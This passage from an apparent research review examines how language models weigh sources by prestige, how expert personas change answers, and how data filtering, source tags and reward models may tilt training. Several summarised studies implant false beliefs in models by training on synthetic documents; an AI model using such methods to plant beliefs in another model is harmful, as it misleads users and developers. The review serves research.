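Here P(A) is the probability the model assigns to answer A. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

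This ranking isn't evidence of bias, since most people would believe a civil registry over an account called @GrantedMortal7505 about a stranger's date of birth. Academic titles had only a weak effect, which also looks reasonable because a doctorate does little to help someone know where a stranger was born.

Schuster and colleagues found a clearer fault when they repeated the less trusted answer. They set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

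- Two users each had their own copy of the same table. The models now preferred the users' answer, and the average preference moved by 33.9 points.
- One user's table appeared twice. The preference moved by 30.0 points, and the models again preferred the user's answer.
- Two users' names appeared above a single table. The preference moved by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the government.

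Suppose a government agency is right 90% of the time, each user is right 70% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. The agency's answer has a 79% chance of being right if one user contradicts it and a 62% chance if two do. Printing the same user's table twice adds no evidence, so the chance should stay at 79%. But the models responded to the duplicate almost as strongly as to a second user. Adding a second user had little effect when both users shared one table, which is easier to defend because one may have copied it from the other.

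The number of times a claim appears can therefore affect a model's choice more than who makes it or how many people do. This fits a learner sensitive to frequency better than one sensitive to prestige. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success combining a prompt about credibility with further training of one small model. This reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when a government source was compared with an unattributed table, and kept 72.5% of the model's original preference for the government source.

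Asking models directly which sources are more credible is a poor substitute for these tests. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one kind of source as more credible but favoured the other when the two conflicted.

### Choosing news stories and journals

Brand names also influence which articles a model picks for a reader. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on news stories about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. For each event, the model had to choose one of three articles and explain why.

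The larger models mostly favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Khan and colleagues swapped the labels, putting the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets on right-leaning stories, the models tended to choose those stories instead. The outlet's name influenced the choice more than the story's text. Smaller models had weaker preferences. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

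Swapping labels shows what drove the choice, but an outlet's name is also evidence about things the text doesn't reveal, such as whether anyone checked the quotations. To judge whether these models trusted the right outlets by the right amount, we would need to know how accurate the outlets are, which Khan and colleagues didn't measure. The problem is greater in their controlled experiments, where models had to choose which of two versions of a story with the same meaning had higher journalistic standards, with almost no evidence except the outlets' names.

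Some of the preferences depended sensibly on the paper's subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name appeared on a paper about health, but 19% of the time when it appeared on a paper about computer vision, so the journal's fame alone doesn't explain their choices.

Some of the models' preferences among sources are hard to defend. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names of some sources with credentials, models could rank sources differently depending on whether the prompt gave an outlet's age or its founding year, which is the same information. Some models preferred sources with more followers, and others preferred those with fewer. The models did use one credential consistently, the H5-index, which is the largest number h such that a journal published h articles in the past five years with at least h citations each. The H5-index is the closest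 to a track record of all the cues in these experiments on news and journals, but citations measure attention from other researchers, and a much-cited article can be wrong.

Language models don't always favour high-status people when the task is to help someone rather than judge a claim. In *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), models played a professor who could share a paper or dataset with only one person. Most models favoured PhD candidates over tenured professors, perhaps because tenured professors have other ways to get a paper.

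### Affiliations on papers and applications

The effects are much smaller when a model has a whole manuscript to read. *Prestige over merit* used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, as both editor and reviewer for ten papers published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers disguised the papers and gave them invented authors from Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. They collected 402,500 responses, enough to detect very small differences.

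Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. For a paper that would otherwise score 80 out of 100, that is less than one point. Recommendations to reject rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, or one extra recommendation for every 200 papers, and the editor's decisions to reject a paper without review didn't change detectably. The effect could be larger for borderline papers, since all ten papers tested had already been good enough for a leading journal.

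Naming an author made more difference than the author's university. The reviewer recommended rejecting papers with a named author 1.7 percentage points less often than anonymous papers. If we add the two estimates, an author at one of the little-known universities still did about 1.2 points better than an anonymous one, an advantage that prestige can't explain.

An affiliation can carry information about a paper's reliability even when the text is identical, because a reviewer can't see everything that makes a paper reliable, such as how carefully the laboratory handled its samples. *Prestige over merit* therefore doesn't quite show that the penalty is a bias when it argues that the affiliation carried no information because the text was identical. Suppose that among papers that read equally well, 80% of those from famous universities prove reliable and 79% of the others do. A reviewer would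 then be right to score the papers from famous universities slightly higher. A journal may still want reviewers to ignore affiliations for the sake of fairness, but that is a different objection.

A side experiment in the audit gives better evidence of error. The researchers had another model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the invented authors. It gave tenure far more often to those at Harvard and Stanford, but tenure is actually more common at universities that do less research. So at least some of what models associate with prestige is wrong, though a mistaken belief about tenure needn't affect how a model scores a paper.

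*Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* found similarly small effects in four models that scored applications for jobs, loans, scholarships and grants from 0 to 10. A prestigious university raised the score by 0.185 points on average (95% interval 0.093 to 0.275), and a developed country raised it by 0.126. In a separate experiment, applicants with Arabic names scored 0.094 points higher than those with English names. This difference wasn't significant, but the interval ran from −0.015 to 0.204, so the effect of names could be as large as the effect of prestige.

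The name of a journal mattered far more. Applicants who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than those who had published in a little-known journal, whose editor-in-chief is one of the paper's authors. This is also the easiest effect to justify, because *Nature* is much harder to get into and the applicants therefore differed in achievement as well as in label. This makes it weaker evidence of prestige bias than the smaller effect of universities.

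### When status labels fail

One experiment seems to show that a status label loses its influence when it contradicts ability. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, a master's thesis, Barkett (2026) had two models rate how positive a film review was, then showed each model the other's rating and let it revise its own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, and others combined GPT-4.1-nano with the older and weaker GPT-3.5-turbo.

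| Pair | Labels | First model deferred (%) | Second model deferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24.1 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1 | 74.1 |

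Status labels produced a clear hierarchy between identical models. When the weaker model was labeled senior, both models deferred about three-quarters of the time and the hierarchy disappeared. Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh status cues.

The other rows make it doubtful that capability decided who deferred. If it had, GPT-3.5-turbo should have deferred more than its partner when their labels were equal, but the two deferred almost equally often. Mixed pairs may have deferred more in general because different models disagree more. Two copies of one model will often give the same rating, which leaves neither anything to defer to.

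A simpler explanation is that the label had little effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, which deferred 74% to 78% of the time whether it was senior, junior or equal. GPT-4.1-nano deferred much less when it was senior, whoever its partner was. It may have been imitating a senior expert more than judging its partner, as the persona view would predict. A researcher could separate these explanations by pairing two different models of equal ability that both respond to labels.

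### Telling the model how accurate the source is

Of these experiments, only *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) told models how often their advisers were right, so only it can compare the models' deference with the level implied by Bayes' rule. Nine models played a clinician, a lawyer and an investment analyst. In each case, the model received one piece of evidence of its own and the opinions of one to three advisers, and the prompt stated how reliable the evidence and the advisers were. The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each source. A weight of 1 is correct, and a higher weight means too much trust.

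| Task | Stated accuracy (%) | Weight on own evidence | Weight on human advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55 | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Medical | 66.7 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Investment | 70 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The models trusted weak advisers too much and better advisers too little. They gave AI and human advisers almost exactly the same weights. The researchers interpret the legal result as a shift towards following the crowd when evidence is poor, as people sometimes do.

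The models may have learned from human writing that advisers are usually somewhat reliable, and only partly adjusted that assumption to the accuracies stated in the prompt. This would explain the weights without any bias towards the crowd. The weights multiply the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. An adviser who is right 55% of the time has log-odds of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Multiplying by 1.55 gives 0.31, the log-odds of an adviser who is right about 58% of the time. The same calculation turns 66.7% into 61% and 70% into 65%. So the models responded to the stated accuracy, but they treated all the advisers as closer to 60% accurate than they were.

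Each level of accuracy also came with its own task, so the legal setting may have made the models more deferential. The prompts described the advisers as equally experienced, so the experiment varied accuracy but not status. The experiments on verified sources, physicians, newspapers and universities varied status without varying accuracy, so none of them meets the requirement of the track-record test, which is to vary a source's record of right and wrong answers while keeping its title the same.

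## When a model plays an expert, does it gain expertise or only the manner?

A status label can also describe the model itself. Users often begin a prompt with a line such as "You are an experienced cardiologist" in the hope of better answers, a practice called expert persona prompting. The prompt supplies only the label, so the model's answers show what it associates with expertise. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, expert personas changed the manner of answers fairly reliably, while accuracy usually stayed about the same or fell. But a prompt can't add knowledge, so a persona could not have improved the accuracy of a model that was already using all the knowledge it had.

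### Questions with right answers

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, gave six fairly small models personas such as a mathematician, a software engineer and a humanities scholar. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a paragraph-long one of about 150 tokens. These figures seem to come from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives results for the five models the paper reports in full.

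| Model | No persona (%) | Persona matched to the subject (%) | Average of all 12 personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama-8B distilled from R1 | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| Qwen-7B distilled from R1 | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

The 12 personas include a critic and a storyteller, yet on average they reduce accuracy about as much as the matched personas do. So most of the loss seems to come from using any persona, expert or not.

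Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model to follow instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Some of the results look more like a problem with the test. For social science questions, the "matched" persona was just a helpful assistant, but it cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so losing access to knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The researchers scored the model's probabilities for the answer letters without letting it write anything, and the persona may have changed which letters it favored.

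The damage extended beyond multiple choice. Without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly answered that the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice is 35/36. The mathematician persona, which in its longer versions describes someone who double-checks every calculation, led it to count nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from testing nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert.

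The two results conflict less than they seem to. "No significant difference" doesn't rule out a small loss, since a drop of 3.6 points might not reach significance on a task with 400 questions, though it easily would on MMLU's 14,000. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also took the answers from the text the models wrote, which avoids the problem with answer letters.

Some of the personas also contained hints. Another model wrote a persona for each question at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history, or in Minoan civilisation. In one task, models had to answer from a passage that contradicts real-world facts, and a sample persona described an expert at applying information from a text even when it contradicts what the expert knows. That description includes instructions for the task, so a better score wouldn't show that the model had become more expert.

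### Names and favourite colours

If a persona helps by drawing on expert knowledge, irrelevant details about the persona shouldn't affect accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this by telling models only that they had a certain name, such as Gustavo or Yumi, or a favourite colour. Accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case.

That figure is the largest drop for any name or colour in any task and model, so it says little about the typical effect. The researchers also judged each model on each task by the worst of twelve names or six colours, which makes chance differences look like real ones. Suppose that colours have no effect, and that each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant drop. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one of six colours shows a drop is

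1 − 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.14

With twelve names it is about 0.26. Irrelevant details made a significant difference in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, so chance could explain the lowest figure but not the highest. An analysis that averaged over the names and colours also found a significant loss.

Personas written for each question never significantly harmed Llama-3.1-70B's performance, but personas with a favourite colour made a significant difference in 59% of tasks. If a model is that sensitive to the wording of its prompt, comparing an expert persona with no persona can't isolate the effect of expertise. The comparison should be with an equally long persona unrelated to the subject.

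Personas with more expertise were slightly more accurate. Each step up in education, from "uneducated" to graduate level, raised accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and each step towards a more specialised expert raised it by 0.8. At that rate, five steps of education would add about 3.5 points, far less than the gap between people with no schooling and people with graduate degrees.

### What changes in open-ended answers

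Personas have clearer effects when a model writes freely. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions covering 38 expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Accuracy | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
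| No role | 3.638 | 4.896 | 4.054 | 4.390 |
| One-line expert role | 3.823 | 4.716 | 4.052 | 4.373 |
| Detailed role chosen to fit the question | 3.923 | 4.550 | 4.005 | 4.382 |

The answers became deeper but less clear, and the average hardly changed. Xiao and colleagues wrote the detailed roles to encourage professional terminology, so the model was partly following instructions. But the one-line roles only named an expert, and they also made the answers deeper and less clear. This suggests that the model associates experts with writing that is harder to read.

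The rating for depth is less reliable than the one for clarity. Answers with detailed roles were longer and contained more caveats and specialist terms, and a judge that can't easily check the content may mistake these features for expertise. Ratings by specialists would help show whether the answers contained more knowledge or only more vocabulary.

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, another model also gave higher ratings for manner. When asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a financial report, a model without a persona wrote a short, plain request, which scored 7 out of 10. With the persona of a professional writer, it added a subject line, a polite greeting and a list of points for the supervisor to comment on, and scored 9. The list might get better feedback, so the persona may have improved more than the manner.

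Expert personas raised the ratings in five of eight categories, including writing, science and extracting information from a text, and lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities. Each category had only ten questions, so many of these changes are within the margin of error. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell from 7.40 to 6.75, with margins of error of 0.58 and 1.0. Mistral-7B's ratings fell in all eight categories.

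### An emergency doctor who sees more emergencies

A persona can also change a model's decisions without changing what it knows. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had five medical models decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Telling the models they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by up to about 20 points on 1,466 emergency-department cases. On 201 routine cases, it often lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

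The medical personas also made the models label more patients as emergencies, which could explain both results. Suppose a model labels 60% of real emergencies and 20% of routine cases as emergencies, and a persona adds 20 percentage points to both figures. The model now recognises 80% of the emergencies but wrongly sends 40% of the routine patients to hospital. It looks more expert on emergencies and less expert on routine cases, although it is no better at telling them apart.

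Real emergency physicians may also lean towards treating cases as urgent, since missing a stroke is worse than seeing a patient who didn't need to come. The models may have learned this from physicians' writing. But a good physician would presumably adjust when most patients had minor complaints, and the models didn't adjust enough.

Adding a temperament to the role had inconsistent effects. One model labelled 72% of cases as emergencies when told to be a cautious physician and 69% when told to be a bold one. Another labelled 85% as emergencies in the cautious role and 87% in the bold one.

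### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because their tasks differ. In the comparison by Xiao and colleagues, detailed roles slightly raised the average rating on requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain (from 4.376 to 4.403), but lowered it on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation (from 4.435 to 4.319). Good advice includes caution and structure, while someone who wants to understand inflation mostly needs a clear explanation. A study with mostly advice questions could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one with mostly explanation questions.

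Whether roles seem useful also depends on the measure. They barely change the average rating, but they improve depth enough that someone who looked only at depth would recommend them.

Models also respond differently to personas. In the two models distilled from R1, almost any persona improved the ratings for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it fitted the question. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the kind of reasoning these models learned from R1. If so, a gain from a mathematician persona in such a model is not evidence that the persona added mathematical expertise.

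Longer personas reduced accuracy on MMLU more than shorter ones did, but also influenced behaviour more. The long version of a safety monitor persona raised one model's refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, while the shortest version raised them to only about 62%. *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) likewise found that overlong persona descriptions made the small model Qwen3-4B less accurate. None of these studies compared the long personas with equally long text that described no one, so the lower accuracy may come from the length rather than the character.

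### Caricature

A model that plays an expert might exaggerate whatever distinguishes experts from other people. Researchers have studied this kind of exaggeration mostly in simulations of social groups, where they call it caricature.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed an early way to measure it. Their method first checks whether a classifier can distinguish the simulated person's comments from those of an unspecified "person". If it can, the method asks whether the comments are more about the persona than about the topic:

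exaggeration = (s − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

Here s measures how far the comments lean towards the persona's typical words and away from the topic's. The value for an unspecified person writing about the topic is s₀, and the value for the persona writing about nothing in particular is s₁. A score of 0 means the persona comments like anyone else, and a score of 1 means the topic doesn't affect what the persona writes.

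When GPT-4 simulated a nonbinary person posting about computers and electronics, for example, the posts were mainly about identity. Exaggeration was greatest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas, and for broad topics such as health. But the measure misses some stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, although one who was given no topic wrote about how much she liked her new vacuum cleaner.

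The problem has persisted since GPT-4. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found more repetitive portrayals of marginalised groups. The models also wrote up to 10.5% of self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic details of people who had taken large surveys and compared the models' answers with the real ones. They measured how much of the variation in answers each detail explained. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the models' answers.

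A model could produce such a caricature even if its estimates for both groups were accurate. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals trust banks, politics explains only 1% of the variation in trust. But if a model gives the most likely answer for each person, every simulated conservative trusts banks and no simulated liberal does, so politics explains all of the variation.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the exaggeration mostly remained when Chen and colleagues asked the models to give a probability for every answer instead of choosing one. The question about banks is also an extreme case. In the American survey, the models typically exaggerated by about 3 to 10 percentage points, and the larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

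Expert personas may be caricatures too. The emergency physician persona that sees too many emergencies and the specialist persona that is hard to follow both seem to exaggerate real tendencies. To confirm this, a researcher would have to ask real specialists the same questions and check whether the model uses more jargon and caveats than they do.

Even so, caricature wouldn't be evidence that models favour signs of status. In the 2023 study, many of the most exaggerated personas belonged to marginalised groups. Models seem to exaggerate whatever makes a group distinctive, whether or not people admire it.

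### Whether the model already used what it knew

The strongest evidence that a persona has little control over a model's knowledge comes from asking models to play someone who knows less. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used 750 reading-comprehension questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11 had attempted. The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right. When told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", GPT-5.4 got 97.4% right and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%.

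Balog and Bakken came closer to the pupils' results by limiting how many statements from the text the model could keep before it answered. Telling the model to be a child had not imposed such a limit.

This doesn't fit well with a simple version of the persona selection model, in which a character's traits come as a bundle, so a model playing a child should also make a child's reading mistakes. Post-training may explain why it doesn't. Developers reward assistants for correct answers, and assistants may keep giving them whatever character they play. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) also points out that most research on personas has studied competent characters, who behave much as the model does by default.

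If an assistant gives its best answer even when playing a ten-year-old, it probably also does so with no persona. A cardiologist persona then has no unused knowledge to add, so its failure to raise accuracy doesn't show that the model associates cardiologists only with a way of talking.

A fairer test would use a base model, which hasn't been trained to give correct answers. A researcher could have it write the reply to a medical question on a forum, attributed once to a cardiologist and once to a worried relative. If the cardiologist's replies are correct more often, the model has learned that expertise includes knowledge, but if they differ only in vocabulary, it has learned just the manner.

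## At which stage of training does a tilt toward status enter?

A tilt toward status can enter when developers choose the training text, when a model learns from that text, or when post-training rewards some answers over others. The first route is well documented because developers describe how they filter web pages. For the second, experiments show that a model can learn more from a source that has been reliable, which is close to prestige bias but not the same. The case for post-training is mostly inference because the audits of names and affiliations tested finished assistants, not their base models.

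### Choosing the text

A developer who wants a model to learn more from journals than from forums doesn't need to change the loss. Every token counts equally, so a source's weight is simply its share of the tokens. If source i supplies a fraction wᵢ of the raw text, a filter keeps a fraction kᵢ of that, and the developer repeats what is left rᵢ times, its share of the training text is

wᵢkᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼkⱼrⱼ

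Suppose journals supply 1% of the raw text and forums the other 99%. A filter that keeps 80% of the journal text and 8% of the forum text raises the journals' share to 9%. Then showing the model the remaining journal text three times and the forum text once raises it to 23%.

Real filters work on the same principle. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text. A language model rated 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, a simpler program learned to predict those ratings, and the collection includes only pages that the program scored at 3 or more. Other developers have used programs that select pages resembling Wikipedia, which comes closer to choosing a prestigious demonstrator.

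A small share of sites can supply most of the text in a filtered collection. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that the most common 2% of web domains supplied 65% of the text in DCLM, another filtered collection. An average domain in that group therefore supplied about 90 times as much text as an average domain outside it. These figures describe only the filtered collection, and large sites publish more to begin with, so we can't tell how much of the imbalance comes from the filter.

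Neither filter looks up an author's reputation, so a careful explanation of tides might pass even if an amateur wrote it. But educational content often comes in educated prose, and a filter trained on ratings may partly reward that prose. A language model produced the ratings for FineWeb-Edu, so any bias it had toward textbook style could affect what later models learn from.

The number of documents that repeat a claim strongly affects whether a model accepts it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents supporting false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model typically began to accept a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A filter that leaves thousands of documents repeating one source's claim and only a few repeating another's may therefore determine which claim the model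 accepts, regardless of how the model weighs the sources.

### Learning which sources to learn from

Source weighting in the strict sense means learning more from one source than from another that supplies just as much text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether this can happen (*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, 2024).

They took 4,000 famous people and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases. In the first stage, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on questions and answers about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did for a living (queen), and on separate one-line definitions, such as "xyz" being Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and definitions with the unreliable tag never did.

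In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, all of them true, with the same two tags but no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were random and changed in each of the 20 repetitions, so the difference must have come from the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned later, although nobody had designed it to.

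The reported differences were small but significant. The gap was considerably larger for direct questions about the name behind an alias than for questions about the person's life.

The model learned to predict definitions with either tag equally well, but it used those with the reliable tag more when answering questions. Equal loss on two sources therefore doesn't guarantee that a model learns equally from both. The training objective has no term for a source's standing, but a model can learn to treat sources as if there were one.

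When the good tag was right only half the time in the first stage, the model ignored the tags. When it was right 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than whether the definition was true. The model learned false definitions with the good tag more strongly than true ones with the bad tag, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. This resembles trusting a professor with a good record even when the professor is wrong.

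In one result that doesn't fit, the model named the people behind aliases more accurately when their new definitions carried a third tag it had never seen than when they carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain this. The effect disappeared when the model trained on everything in a single stage, so it may be related to the break between stages.

### How an earlier record could change later learning

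Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns gradients, which give the direction in which training adjusts a model's parameters. Let g_d be the gradient of the loss on a definition and g_q the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. After one small training step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question changes by about

−η(g_d · g_q)

The more closely the two gradients point in the same direction, the more a training step on the definition helps with the question. If the product in brackets is 0.3 for a definition with the reliable tag and 0.1 for one with the unreliable tag, the same step helps three times as much when the tag is reliable.

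The researchers measured these gradients after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. As predicted, the gradients were better aligned for the reliable tag. In theory, training on small batches of examples should also encourage alignment, and the effect did weaken as batches grew. But large batches made the model worse at the whole task, which makes this evidence less convincing.

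Alternatively, the model may store definitions with the two tags in different places and learn to retrieve them from only one. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which tag an alias had come with from the model's internal activity during a question. The classifier failed for the standard word order, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the tag when it answered, although it could still have been retrieving definitions from only one place.

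The effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in a small model trained from scratch on number puzzles and in an image classifier, so it doesn't depend on anything language models learn about human status. But all these experiments used toy data, and nobody has yet shown how strong the effect is in ordinary pretraining.

In cultural evolution terms, this is closer to a success bias than a prestige bias. The reliable tag had influence because it was useful, and no text in the experiment praised, cited or deferred to it. If prestigious sources are also more useful for predicting other text, as an encyclopedia presumably is, a model could learn more from them without any separate preference for prestige.

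### Labelling sources during pretraining

Source labels can also help a model store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. An eighth of the text was useful biographies, in which each person appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies, which covered so many people that each appeared less than once on average.

The junk reduced the useful knowledge that the models stored by a factor of up to 20. Starting every useful biography with a special token limited the reduction to a factor of two, and eliminated it when each person in those biographies appeared 300 times.

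Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org, and conclude that models can identify knowledge-rich domains on their own. But the junk biographies were as true as the useful ones and differed only in how often their facts were repeated. Junk about 1,000 people, repeated over and over, did no harm. So a tabloid that kept repeating the same stories might benefit from a label as much as an encyclopedia would.

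Gao and colleagues put each document's real web domain name in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model, trained without domain names, averaged 55.7% after the same amount of training text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

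Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well, so the model didn't need to recognise a famous name. It could still have learned which strings came with useful text, as models did with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but they also suggest that labels may just help a model organise its training text, without any notion of quality. Another of their results slightly supports the second explanation, since labels describing only a document's topic, such as "gaming forum", raised the average to 56.6%.

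Fan and colleagues found that quality scores given to one decimal place helped as much as full web addresses. With either, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Scores rounded to 3, 4 or 5 did not speed up training, which explains why the earlier *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) concluded that only web addresses do. If the benefit came from knowing which pages to trust, we might expect even a rough score to help somewhat.

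Full web addresses raised the average test score from 46.7% to 47.7%, while domain names alone raised it to 47.2%. The rest of an address often describes the page's subject, so about half of this small gain may be unrelated to who published the page.

Training with labels can also make models worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text they are reading, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages.

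A label can also change which writer a model imitates. Gao and colleagues gave their trained model a commonsense test with different web addresses at the top. It scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so source weighting doesn't explain the differences. They fit the view that a text predictor learns many kinds of speaker and the prompt determines which one it imitates.

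### When the text carries no label

Most pretraining text has no source labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, argues that models must therefore tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. If so, a model might learn more from text that merely sounds reliable.

Some evidence supports the first step of this argument. Fan and colleagues put the same five meaningless tokens in front of every document. The model came to process these tokens differently depending on the quality of the document that followed, with no clear difference by topic or format. A model can therefore pick up something like quality from the text alone. The experiment didn't test whether it then learns more from the better-sounding documents.

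Slocum and colleagues came closer to testing prestige itself. They rewrote their synthetic documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous and credible, fictional, or missing. These changes did not affect how far the model accepted the false claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken acceptance on some tests, but the rewritten documents were often more generic too, so we can't be sure that the loss of expert style was responsible.

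The design may have hidden an effect of famous names. The standard training set contained 40,000 documents about one claim, but acceptance of the more plausible claims was already high after 10,000, so a respected name could not have raised it much further. A test with 2,000 documents, when the model's acceptance was still inconsistent, would be more sensitive.

Explicit warnings about a source don't always stop a model from believing it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained on documents that flagged a claim as false came to believe it. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents were presented as coming from an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won gold in the 100 metres.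 Correcting the claims directly, for instance by naming the real winner, still left an average belief rate of 39.9%. Penman (2026) reports the same problem in *Epistemic Goggles* with documents labelled as fiction.

Models ignore a plain warning but respond to random strings used as tags, probably because Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first training stage contained questions that a model could answer better by treating the tags differently. A plain statement that a document is unreliable provides no such incentive. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training favours representing a claim as true. They found that models could learn to include the negation but tended to lose it with further training.

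Prestige cues such as titles and affiliations are also statements about a source, so this evidence suggests they should influence what a model learns only if giving them weight has helped it predict other text.

### What raters reward

Post-training could tilt a model toward a high-status manner if raters prefer that manner. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers often rated models trained to imitate ChatGPT as highly as ChatGPT, although the imitators had much less factual knowledge. But the answers differed in content as well as style. To measure a preference for style alone, a researcher would have to show raters two versions of an answer with the same facts but different confidence, length or formatting.

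Even a slight preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more confident of two equally correct answers 55% of the time. A reward model that learns this exactly will give the confident answer a reward that is higher by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. Developers often train a language model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

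π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀(y) is the probability the model gave to answer y before this training, π(y) is the probability afterwards, and r(y) is the reward. If the model began by giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, it will end up giving the confident one 88% of the time.

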